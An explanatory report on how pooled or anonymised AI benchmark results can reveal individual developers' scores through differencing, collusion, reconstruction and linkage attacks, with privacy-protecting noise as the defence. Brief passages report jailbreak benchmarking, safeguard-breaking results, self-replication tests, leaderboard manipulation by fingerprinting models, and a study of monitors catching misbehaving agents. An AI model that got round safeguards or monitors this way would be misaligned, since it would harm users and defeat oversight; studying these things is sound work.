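# Differential privacy and what aggregated benchmark results reveal about a developer's model

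## Why evaluation results are pooled and what developers want to keep private

Evaluators use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it completes correctly. An evaluator that has tested models from several developers can publish each score under the developer's name, or it can pool the scores and publish only an aggregate. An aggregate is a summary computed from several developers' results, such as a mean, a maximum, a count or a trend line. Each developer whose results go into the aggregate is called a participant.

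Pooling leaves individual scores unpublished, but readers can sometimes work them out, especially if they already know some of the numbers. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much they can learn. The publisher adds enough random noise to the aggregate that changing one participant's data changes the probability of any published value by no more than a set factor. This noise makes the results less accurate, and inaccurate results create risks when the tests concern dangerous capabilities.

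### What a score measures

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes several kinds of test that it has used on more than 30 models since November 2023. One is a set of over 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates in relevant subjects score about 38 per cent. In another, a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and is marked out of ten, with a mark below five meaning that an essential component is missing. Agent tests place the model in a simulated environment, such as a computer network built for attack practice, and record how far it gets. Tests of safeguards, the defences that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, can measure how long an expert needs to get round them. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

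A model's capability profile is its set of scores across many benchmarks or risk areas. A profile contains more information than any single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) illustrates this with three models scored on two criteria, where lower is better. Their profiles are (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). If both criteria count equally, the second model wins with an average of 0.4 against 0.5 for the others. If only the second criterion counts, the third model wins. A rival who sees the whole profile learns a model's strengths and weaknesses, which an average conceals.

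### Who wants to know, and why evaluators pool

Each developer wants to learn how its own model and its rivals' models perform, while revealing as little as possible about its own. The evaluator wants close access to the model and wants to keep its test questions from the developer. A regulator needs to know whether any model has exceeded some limit and, if so, whose. The public, including customers choosing a model and people whom a misused model could hurt, shares that interest but has less power to demand an answer. One of these parties, usually the evaluator, also acts as curator, which means it holds the exact results and releases the aggregate.

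Evaluators pool results partly because they depend on developers for access to models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can withdraw. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome score under a developer's name may well have more trouble getting access to that developer's next model.

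Pooling can also suit the purpose of a publication. The AI Security Institute wanted to show trends rather than compare developers, and it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives two reasons for sharing results more widely: public understanding and a shared evidence base for policy. A trend line partly serves both aims. The industry consortium MLCommons has also published pooled results.

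### Three secrets

An evaluation can involve three separate secrets: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the test questions, and the result.

Bucknall and colleagues describe what information the developer and the evaluator each want to keep private and what each needs from the other. They call it a mutual privacy problem when each needs something that the other would rather hide. The developer's private information includes the weights, the training data, the exact version of the model and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator's consists of its test sets and methods. Common practice protects the developer better than the evaluator, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the evaluator has to send its questions there and trust the developer not to keep a copy. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a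 "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Neither side's private set includes the score. Even perfectly hiding the weights and questions during the test does not limit what a published score reveals, whether it appears alone or in an average. Differential privacy addresses this problem for pooled results.

Researchers have also used differential privacy to stop leaderboards from leaking hidden test answers to developers who submit one model after another, as in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) and the work of Allouah and Duchi. Noise added to a pooled result has a different purpose, which is to protect the developers' scores from readers.

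### What a score gives away

The most ordinary reason for hiding a result is commercial secrecy. Developers already withhold their architectures, training methods and ways of running a model because competitors could copy them. A score discloses none of these directly, but competitors can infer from a sudden jump in one area that something worked and that the area is worth their money. Developers may also hide poor safeguard scores for security. Bucknall and colleagues note that leaked details of safeguards could help attackers to bypass them, and a named ranking of safeguards would at least show attackers where to start. Customers would see the ranking too, so a developer with weak safeguards has a selfish reason for secrecy as well as a legitimate one.

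Results are more sensitive when the model is unreleased, because outsiders cannot test it themselves and the score may be their only evidence that it exists. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) discusses an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, its developer, Anthropic, disclosed that it had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement gave defenders a reason to patch their systems, but competitors also learned from it what Anthropic could now build. Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response. The evidence of a reaction is better in another case, in which OpenAI has reported that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

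### Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous

Secrecy might protect safety as well as profits if developers speed up when they learn about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this argument as a short mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and then chooses its level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

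Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that trims its precautions by a sliver ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two balance at s = μ/(en), and no team has a reason to move from there. (Where this or either of the next two formulas gives more than 1, teams simply take full precautions.)

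A team's precautions depend on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x sets its precautions at x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. When every capability is public, the winner sets its precautions at Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, however capable it is.

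The table shows the resulting probability of disaster for two teams. The percentages are own arithmetic from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity e | Capability range μ | No team knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Every capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
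| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The last two columns matter most for evaluation results, because a developer generally has a fair idea of how its own model performs, and publishing named scores moves the race from private knowledge (the fourth column) towards public knowledge (the fifth). When capability counts for a lot, this usually raises the danger. With private knowledge, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μⁿ. With public knowledge, a reckless team can win if the two best teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks only like 1/μ. In the row with enmity 0.5 and range 1, however, public knowledge lowers the danger. The paper's abstract states without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, which is a stronger claim than the paper's formulas support.

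One assumption does much of the work: the team with the highest c − s wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it for a race between two states. They let luck in through a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race. If the states' net performances (capability minus precautions) are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

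e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the older model returns. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less and states that are close to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect prevails only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. Otherwise public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, although states would do at least as well not knowing even their own capability. In the case they plot, with a capability range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier once decisiveness (m) passes about 6. This threshold gives little idea of how much risk openness adds. At the same capability range and enmity,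 the 2013 formulas, which describe a fully decisive race, put the risk at about 49.5 per cent whether knowledge is public or private (own arithmetic).

Their historical cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Secrecy fed the race because the United States wrongly thought it was behind. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows that openness can also feed a race. It was a public demonstration between close competitors, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

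*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that falling behind leads teams to develop AI less safely. However, the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the race was short and carried only private risks.

In more recent theoretical work, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that could both limit their pace to that of safety research. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, one can race and build a lead before the other responds. For example, if safety research moves at half the speed of an all-out race, a six-month delay gives the racing firm a lead worth three months of racing (own arithmetic). At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the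 firms could shorten it. But in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), faster detection can also undermine restraint. When firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped. Agreement to stop early may then collapse, until still faster detection restores it.

In Ding's model, a laboratory can warn the public of a verified danger without giving any measure of its progress. Competitors still infer that the laboratory has probably advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and some competitors speed up in response. Advanced laboratories lose more from this pursuit, so they keep quiet more often. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one reduces the pursuit that each public warning sets off. If the same holds for test results, an evaluator that insisted on naming participants would tend to lose those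 whose scores mattered most.

None of these models includes an aggregate result, which gives competitors partial knowledge. They also don't include measurements of enmity, decisiveness or trust among today's AI companies. They offer equally reasonable arguments for limiting what rivals learn in some conditions and for telling them more in others.

### The interest in knowing whose model is dangerous

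People outside the industry have the simpler concern of choosing a model. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute reports that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort varied enormously. For biological misuse, one model took an expert about 40 times as long to break as another released six months earlier. The institute adds that safeguards differ greatly between providers, but it doesn't name those it compared. A company choosing a model for its laboratory staff therefore learns that the choice matters, but not which model has stronger safeguards.

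The AI Security Institute does not always keep the models it tests anonymous. It published its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under the model's name, and noted that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. A compromise is to give regulators the names in confidence and the public a summary, much as California's reporting law for frontier developers does with safety incidents.

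In a small example of this conflict, five developers, A to E, each submit one model to a test of a dangerous capability. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more capable and so more worrying model. A scores 0.50, B 0.55, C 0.60, D 0.65 and E 0.80. The evaluator, acting as curator, publishes only the mean, 0.62.

No developer scored exactly 0.62, and that average doesn't show that E's model scored 0.15 above D's, the second highest. A regulator would want to know about this gap, since an average can hide a single dangerous model. E would prefer to keep it private, and D has the most obvious use for the information. D can also work out more than an ordinary reader can. Five scores with a mean of 0.62 add up to 3.10, so D can subtract its own 0.65 to get the total for the other four.

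## How one developer's score can be recovered from published aggregates

### Subtraction and collusion

D's subtraction leaves 2.45 for A, B, C and E together, or 0.6125 each on average (own arithmetic, like all the calculations with these invented scores). D knows that its rivals score slightly below it on average and that at least one scored 0.6125 or more, but it doesn't know that E is far ahead.

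When a published average covers a group of two, each member can work out the other's value. Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2019), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, describe a statistical agency that accurately reports that a block has two residents with an average age of 35. Either resident can double the average and subtract their own age to get the other's. Garfinkel and colleagues call this an improper disclosure, even though the agency published only aggregate figures.

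In a group of five, D needs the scores of A, B and C to work out E's. If they share them, the four developers can add 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 to get 2.30, then subtract that from the group's total of 3.10 to get E's score, exactly 0.80. Rounding the published mean protects E's score only slightly. A mean published as 0.62 could be anything from 0.615 to 0.625, which puts the total between 3.075 and 3.125 and E's score between 0.775 and 0.825.

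D can also estimate E's score without colluding with A, B and C. If they have released their models, D can buy access and run a similar test, or estimate their results from other scores they have published. Suppose each of these three estimates is within 0.02 of the truth. D's figure for E is then within 0.06, plus 0.025 for rounding, so D would place E between about 0.71 and 0.89. This works even if E's model is unreleased and D has never used it. E's privacy therefore depends on what its rivals know about one another, which neither E nor the evaluator controls.

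### Comparing two releases

An outsider with no score of their own can do a similar sum if the evaluator publishes twice. Suppose a sixth developer, F, joins the test and the published mean moves from 0.62 to 0.65. Six scores averaging 0.65 add up to 3.90 and the earlier five added up to 3.10, so F scored

6 × 0.65 − 5 × 0.62 = 0.80.

Privacy researchers call this differencing. Rounding to two decimals makes the resulting estimate less precise than one obtained through collusion, because both means carry a rounding error. The error is at most 6 × 0.005 from the new mean plus 5 × 0.005 from the old one, or 0.055 in all, so F scored between 0.745 and 0.855. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.70, any reader could tell that F had exceeded it.

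Rounding protects better in large groups. When a 31st participant joins 30 others, two-decimal means leave an error of up to 0.305 in the newcomer's recovered score, so the reader learns very little. A third decimal place cuts that error to about 0.03, so an evaluator that publishes extra digits removes the protection.

Differencing also requires the first five scores to stay the same. If the evaluator retested everyone and each of the five had improved by 0.02, the calculation would overstate F's score by 0.10. If two developers join at the same time, differencing gives only the sum of their scores.

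The attacker has to know who joined or left, and sometimes the press reports it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models. If an evaluator in that position published a plain mean before and after such a departure, a developer that left alone would expose its old score. If two left together, outsiders could recover only their combined score, but each of the two could subtract its own score to find the other's.

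### Overlapping averages

Evaluators usually publish more than one average, because they break results down by type of model, region or date. Each average adds an equation about the same scores. The table shows five averages that an evaluator might publish about the original five developers.

| Group | Members | Published mean | Total it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | A, B, C, D, E | 0.62 | 3.10 |
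| Models with downloadable weights | A, B, C | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Models released in spring | B, C, D | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Developers based in Europe | C, E | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Developers less than three years old | B, E | 0.675 | 1.35 |

Every average covers at least two developers, and anyone can look up which developers are in each group. Subtracting the second total from the first gives D + E = 1.45, and subtracting the third from the first gives A + E = 1.30. The last two rows give C + E = 1.40 and B + E = 1.35. Adding these four sums gives A + B + C + D + 4E = 5.50. Subtracting the overall total of 3.10 leaves 3E = 2.40, so E scored 0.80, and the other four scores follow. Even if the evaluator rounds all five means to two decimals, the reader knows E's score to within 0.025.

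A reader normally needs n independent equations to recover n unknown scores exactly. Fewer equations can still rule out some values. Without the last row of the table, for example, a reader would know only that E scored somewhere from 0.525 to 1.

The privacy blogger Ted works through a similar puzzle with four people, using average ages to deduce each person's racial group and age. Billions of statistics are too many to work through by hand, but a computer can treat every personal detail as an unknown and solve the resulting equations.

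### What Dinur and Nissim proved

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) proved that adding a small error to each published figure doesn't prevent such calculations if the curator answers enough questions.

The set-up is a database of n records, each of which is 0 or 1. For a benchmark, a 1 could mean that a developer's model exceeded some danger threshold. Each question asks how many participants in a chosen group have a 1, and the curator answers with an error of at most k.

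Suppose first that the curator publishes a count for every possible group. An attacker then searches for any list of zeros and ones whose counts are all within k of the published counts. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. Any list that fits is wrong in at most 4k places. Let m be the number of participants who have a 1 but appear as a 0 on the attacker's list. These participants form a group, so the curator has published a count for them. The true count is m, and the attacker's list gives 0. The published count is within k of both, so m is at most 2k. By the same reasoning, at most another 2k participants have a 0 but appear as a 1.

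With 30 participants and errors no larger than one, the attacker would get at least 26 right (own arithmetic). But 30 participants can form more than a billion groups, and no curator would publish that many counts. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) treats this version of the theorem as an extreme case with little practical relevance.

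The better-known version needs far fewer answers. Counts for about n log² n randomly chosen groups are enough to recover nearly all the records in feasible computing time, provided that the errors stay below the order of √n. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) gives a lower number, on the order of n log n. For 30 participants, n log² n is several hundred counts and √n is about 5.5 (own arithmetic, ignoring constant factors the theorem doesn't specify). An error of five or six in a count of 30 would make it nearly worthless to a regulator.

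Dwork and Nissim conclude in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that unless the number of questions grows more slowly than the database, the curator has to add so much noise that the data become almost useless. But a fixed amount of noise can be enough if the curator also fixes the number of answers in advance.

The theorem describes what happens as n grows large, so it guarantees nothing definite about a group of five. It also assumes many random groups, while an evaluator publishes results for a few sensible ones. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, in which case nobody can tell which is the true one. For example, many different combinations of five scores produce the single published mean of 0.62.

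Still, the attack is practical when the conditions hold. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that gives noisy answers to questions about a private database. In simulations with 50 to 2,950 questions, a personal laptop solved every reconstruction in under four seconds. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, written by some of the same researchers, says that this was, to their knowledge, the first time anyone had reconstructed data from a commercial system built specifically to prevent it.

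Diffix let its users choose the questions, which a printed table of results does not. An evaluator that put its results behind an interactive dashboard, with filters for region, size and release date, would be much closer to Diffix. The original attack also required a complete list of the identifiers in the database, which the researchers had to look for a way to infer. For a benchmark, the equivalent list is the participants' names, which may already be public.

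### Maxima and counts of one

A regulator worried about the most dangerous model may find the highest score more useful than the mean. In the example, the maximum is E's score, 0.80, so no subtraction is needed to recover it. Rounding to two decimals changes the published score by at most 0.005.

Adding participants doesn't make the maximum less sensitive to the top score. If E has the highest score and it rises by 0.10, the maximum also rises by 0.10, whether there are five participants or 30. The mean rises by 0.02 with five participants and by about 0.003 with 30. The maximum is also an upper limit on every other participant's score, so a reader who knows that B took part also knows that B scored no more than 0.80.

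The maximum only partly hides whose score it is. A, B, C and D can each rule themselves out. Customers who follow the field may have a good idea which developer is ahead, which is enough to attach a name to the exact score. A later release can show for certain whose score it is. If F joins and the maximum rises from 0.80 to 0.87 while the other scores stay the same, F scored 0.87.

Small counts have a similar weakness. Suppose the evaluator reports that one of the five models scored above 0.70. Each of the other four developers knows that the model belongs to a rival, and if they pool what they know, they can tell that it is E's. If F joins and the count rises to two, every reader learns that F scored above 0.70.

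A count that includes everyone reveals even more, because a reader only needs to know who took part. The AI Security Institute has published several such results. It broke the safeguards of every system it tested, and it found that every current frontier model it tests gives better troubleshooting advice for laboratory work than human experts do. If a developer has said publicly that the institute tested its current frontier model, readers know that both findings apply to that developer. A count of zero also reveals every participant's result, although a developer would usually be happy to have a clean result known.

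### Dates and step lines in the AI Security Institute's report

Outsiders can also try linkage, which means matching an unlabelled result to a named model using outside information. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government dates to 18 December 2025, shows how much a chart can help with this. The institute says it does not label specific models or companies. The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025, and it plots many of the results against release date, as a line that steps up whenever a model beats the previous best.

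Each step in a best-so-far line gives the score of one model that beat all earlier ones, as accurately as a reader can measure it on the chart, and that model's release date. Developers announce their releases, so a reader can list the models that came out around that date. The list has one strong candidate if only one leading developer released anything that month, but if four did, a reader can't tell from the chart alone which model got the score.

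The text contains similar clues. The institute writes that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete any expert-level cyber task, which is a result for a single model in a known year. It also writes that by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent on its tests of self-replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers. Readers can also calculate the original score from some figures. Experts got 38 per cent on the biology questions and the best model beat them by about 60 per cent, so it scored about 61 per cent (own arithmetic).

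A reader can infer much less about a model that didn't raise the line. If they know the institute tested it, they can infer that it scored no higher than the line at that date, but the institute doesn't list the 30 or more systems it tested and warns that some recent models may be missing. This also makes guesses about which model caused each step less reliable, since the most obvious candidate may not have been tested.

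Other details add uncertainty. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. Some tested models had different safeguards from the public versions, so an outsider who repeated a safeguard test might get a different result. The results also have error bars, and the institute advises readers not to make much of small differences.

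Some charts have no date axis. One gives each model its own row and shows how often it completed three stages of a simulated network attack. Another covers the five highest-scoring models on self-replication. Without dates, these results are harder to link to particular models, although a row with several results is more distinctive than a single number. In its safeguards comparison, the institute dates "Model A" and "Model B" only to 2024 and 2025, and many pairs of models released six months apart would fit.

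Outside information also accumulates after publication, including the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s own evaluation of GPT-5.5. In another comparison, AISI named two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a named evaluation and an anonymous chart use the same tasks, the named score may match a point on the chart and rule that model out for the other points.

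The institute said in its report that it aimed to publish regular editions, but no second edition appears to have followed. Its website still directed readers to the first on 2 December 2026, when the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study of how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI agents. A second edition with the same charts would let readers identify the new steps and narrow the candidates for them to models released or tested between the two editions.

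### Rows without names in the MLCommons benchmark

In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 hazardous prompts to each of 39 text models and recorded how often the response was safe. They then rewrote the prompts using a range of jailbreak techniques and tested the models again. All 39 models did worse under attack, and the average share of safe responses fell from 79.89 to 60.07 per cent, a drop of 19.81 points when calculated before rounding.

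These averages would be fairly safe on their own, but MLCommons also published a result for each model. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* web page has 39 charts, labeled "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39", each showing a grade before and after the attacks. An outsider therefore only has to work out which model each chart describes, not recover its score from an average.

Goel and colleagues report that they used only models with downloadable weights, in line with MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks, and started from the 100 highest-ranked ones on the public leaderboard LM Arena on 28 August 2025. They favoured models that were easy to run and skipped any that failed. An outsider can therefore list about 100 candidates for the 39 places. A typical model on the list has around a 39 per cent chance of being in the test (own arithmetic), and the chance is presumably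 higher for models that commercial hosting services already offered.

Outsiders can run the candidates themselves because the weights are downloadable. The prompts came from the benchmark's practice set for developers, not the hidden official set. Someone with those prompts could repeat the first half of the test and compare grades.

Outsiders would have trouble getting much further. MLCommons has not published the attacks, so they can't reproduce the second half exactly. It numbered the systems by how far their scores fell, which gives no information about the developer. The model that marked the responses was also unreliable. In a trial on 921 examples, it passed 17.1 per cent of the unsafe responses and failed 29.7 per cent of the safe ones. An outsider who used a different model to mark the responses would get different scores.

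The grades are also coarse. There are only five, from Poor to Excellent, and 29 of the 39 systems fell by exactly one, so most systems share their starting and final grades with others. But only one of the three systems that started at Very Good fell two grades to Fair. Anyone who learned from another source that a particular participant's model had those two grades would know which chart belonged to it.

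Even a seemingly technical detail, such as a grade boundary, can reveal a score. MLCommons defines most grades by comparison with a reference model. A system is Very Good if it gives at most half as many unsafe responses as the reference, Fair from one and a half times as many, and Poor from three times as many. The charts mark these boundaries at 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 per cent. Each boundary implies that the reference model gave unsafe responses about 15.4 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

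Developers in the test know more than outsiders. MLCommons said it was describing the attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tested, so an owner knows its model was included and could try to rerun the test and find its own chart. That would leave 38 of the 39 systems unidentified. MLCommons also tested five models that accept images. One of them scored better under attack than without it, which is another count of one. An owner that could recognise its own result among the five would have only four others to consider.

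The extra decimals could also matter in a future release. If MLCommons added a 40th model, left the other 39 results unchanged and again published the average percentage to two decimals, comparing the old and new averages would reveal the new model's score to within 0.4 percentage points (own arithmetic). MLCommons plans, for reasons unrelated to privacy, to improve the marker and switch to hidden prompts, which would prevent this calculation.

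### Recognising a model from its answers

Neither publication includes full sets of the models' answers. When readers can see the answers, removing a model's name does much less to hide its identity, as studies of LM Arena show. On this website, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking. Researchers have tested whether a user could identify the model behind an answer and then vote dishonestly for or against it.

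In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers asked 22 models several kinds of question and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. For each question, they trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish a target model's answers from the other models' by the words used. Half of the answers came from the target, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. With well-chosen questions, the classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate for most models. Even classifying answers by length was more accurate than guessing. The researchers told the leaderboard's operators in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

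Suppose an answer is equally likely to come from any of the 22 models, and the classifier correctly recognises 95 per cent of the target's answers but also attributes 5 per cent of the other models' answers to the target. An answer attributed to the target then comes from it only about 48 per cent of the time, because the other 21 models produce so many false positives. If two answers from the same unnamed model are both attributed to the target, and the errors are independent, the probability rises to 94.5 per cent (own arithmetic). An evaluator that printed a handful of sample answers under the label "Model A" could therefore easily reveal which model it was.

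Those classifiers had an advantage because the attacker picked the questions and trained on answers to the same ones. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) set a harder task. They collected answers from 12 models in six families and trained a language model to recognise each of three targets. They made the training harder by including answers from an imitation of the target. In the test, the detector was given one answer from the target and one from another model, and had to identify the target's. The table compares its accuracy on questions from LM Arena users with that of two simpler methods. Guessing would again score 50 per cent.

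| Target | Length in words | Word counts | Cho and Kim's detector | The detector without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 91% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 85% | 95% | 98% |

The last column is relevant to evaluators who might publish answers but keep their test questions secret. Hiding the question barely helped, because the style of the answer was enough to identify the model. The detector also remained effective against a group of close competitors on the leaderboard, although a more conventional classifier did slightly better for Gemini. Cho and Kim worked offline with single answers in English, so their figures don't directly show how well the method would work on the live site or in other languages. The three target models are also fairly old.

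A third study attributed real unreleased models to their developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers when asked about their identity. Developers were using the site to test private versions of their models under other names. Singh and colleagues traced 27 of these private versions to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

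They found out which developers were testing unreleased models, and how many, but could not see those models' final scores. For a developer that wants to keep a new model quiet, the fact that it is being tested may be more sensitive than its score.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests models are hard to match by score alone. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. An outsider trying to identify the second copy by finding the nearest known score could have picked the wrong model.

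## How a few scores reveal a whole capability profile

A rival that has recovered E's score of 0.80 on one test can also make a fair guess at E's results on other tests, including unpublished ones, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in its public database and measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

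### An average plus a few factors

Imagine a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, so that each row is one model's capability profile. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the only way to fill in a row would be to run every test. The table is low-rank if a few numbers per model are enough to rebuild every row, at least approximately, and the rank is how many numbers that takes. With two, the formula is

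score = benchmark's average + g × first weight + h × second weight + remainder.

The numbers g and h, called factors, depend only on the model, and the weights depend only on the benchmark. Researchers often find the weights by principal component analysis. They first compute the set of weights that accounts for as much as possible of the variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are), then the set that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Each set of weights is a principal component.

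Suppose a rival has worked out the weights from models with public scores, and wants to know how E's new model would do on a test of laboratory planning. The rival has recovered E's dangerous-capability score from published averages, and E has announced its coding score. The numbers are invented, and the calculations are this report's own.

| Test | Average | First weight | Second weight | E's score |
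|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 (recovered) |
| Coding | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.70 (announced) |
| Laboratory planning | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | unknown |

Leaving out the remainder, the known scores give two equations:

0.60 + 0.10g + 0.05h = 0.80
0.60 + 0.10g − 0.05h = 0.70

Adding them gives g = 1.5 and subtracting them gives h = 1. The prediction for laboratory planning is then 0.50 + 0.12 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.70.

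The recovered score doesn't have to be exact, because an error of 0.025 (the rounding error in the earlier collusion example) changes the prediction by only 0.02. Never publishing the laboratory-planning score would therefore do little to protect E, so a privacy guarantee has to cover the whole profile.

How much a few scores reveal about the rest depends on how closely the benchmarks correlate. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) predicts missing scores from known ones using only these correlations, after converting each score to standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average. If a known score has a correlation of 0.8 with the unknown one, the best guess is 0.8 times the known score. That explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance and leaves a typical error of 0.6 standard deviations. If a second known score also has a correlation of 0.8 with the unknown one, and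 of 0.6 with the first, the best guess is the average of the two known scores. That explains 80 per cent of the variance and cuts the error to about 0.45 (own arithmetic). If the two known scores were near-duplicates, the second would add almost nothing. Smola found no significant improvement from more elaborate methods of predicting missing scores.

At Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73, one known score would explain about 53 per cent of the variance and reduce the typical error by about a third (own arithmetic, treating it as an ordinary correlation). That is useful to a rival but reveals much less than a full profile.

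A rival could do this without doing any statistics. Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes a curve for each benchmark of the expected score at each index value. A rival who had recovered a score on one of those benchmarks could use its curve to find the model's approximate index value, then read the expected scores on the other benchmarks off their curves. The method would work badly for specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may have a low index value despite being very capable in their own field.

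### How accurate the predictions are

The most direct evidence comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). Zeng and Papailiopoulos wanted to reduce the cost of running benchmarks, but a rival could use their method to uncover secrets. They collected public scores for 84 models from 13 developers on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3 per cent of the table of models and benchmarks.

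To find the rank, they hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the lowest error. They also looked at smaller tables with no gaps, and two components explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in each. This second check is weaker than it sounds because the tables were so small. The one with 13 benchmarks had only six models, and two components can explain a good part of the variance among six models even in random data.

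The first component is general capability. Every benchmark has a positive weight on it, and the strongest recent models score highest on it. The other component separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research, and it doesn't rank models by strength.

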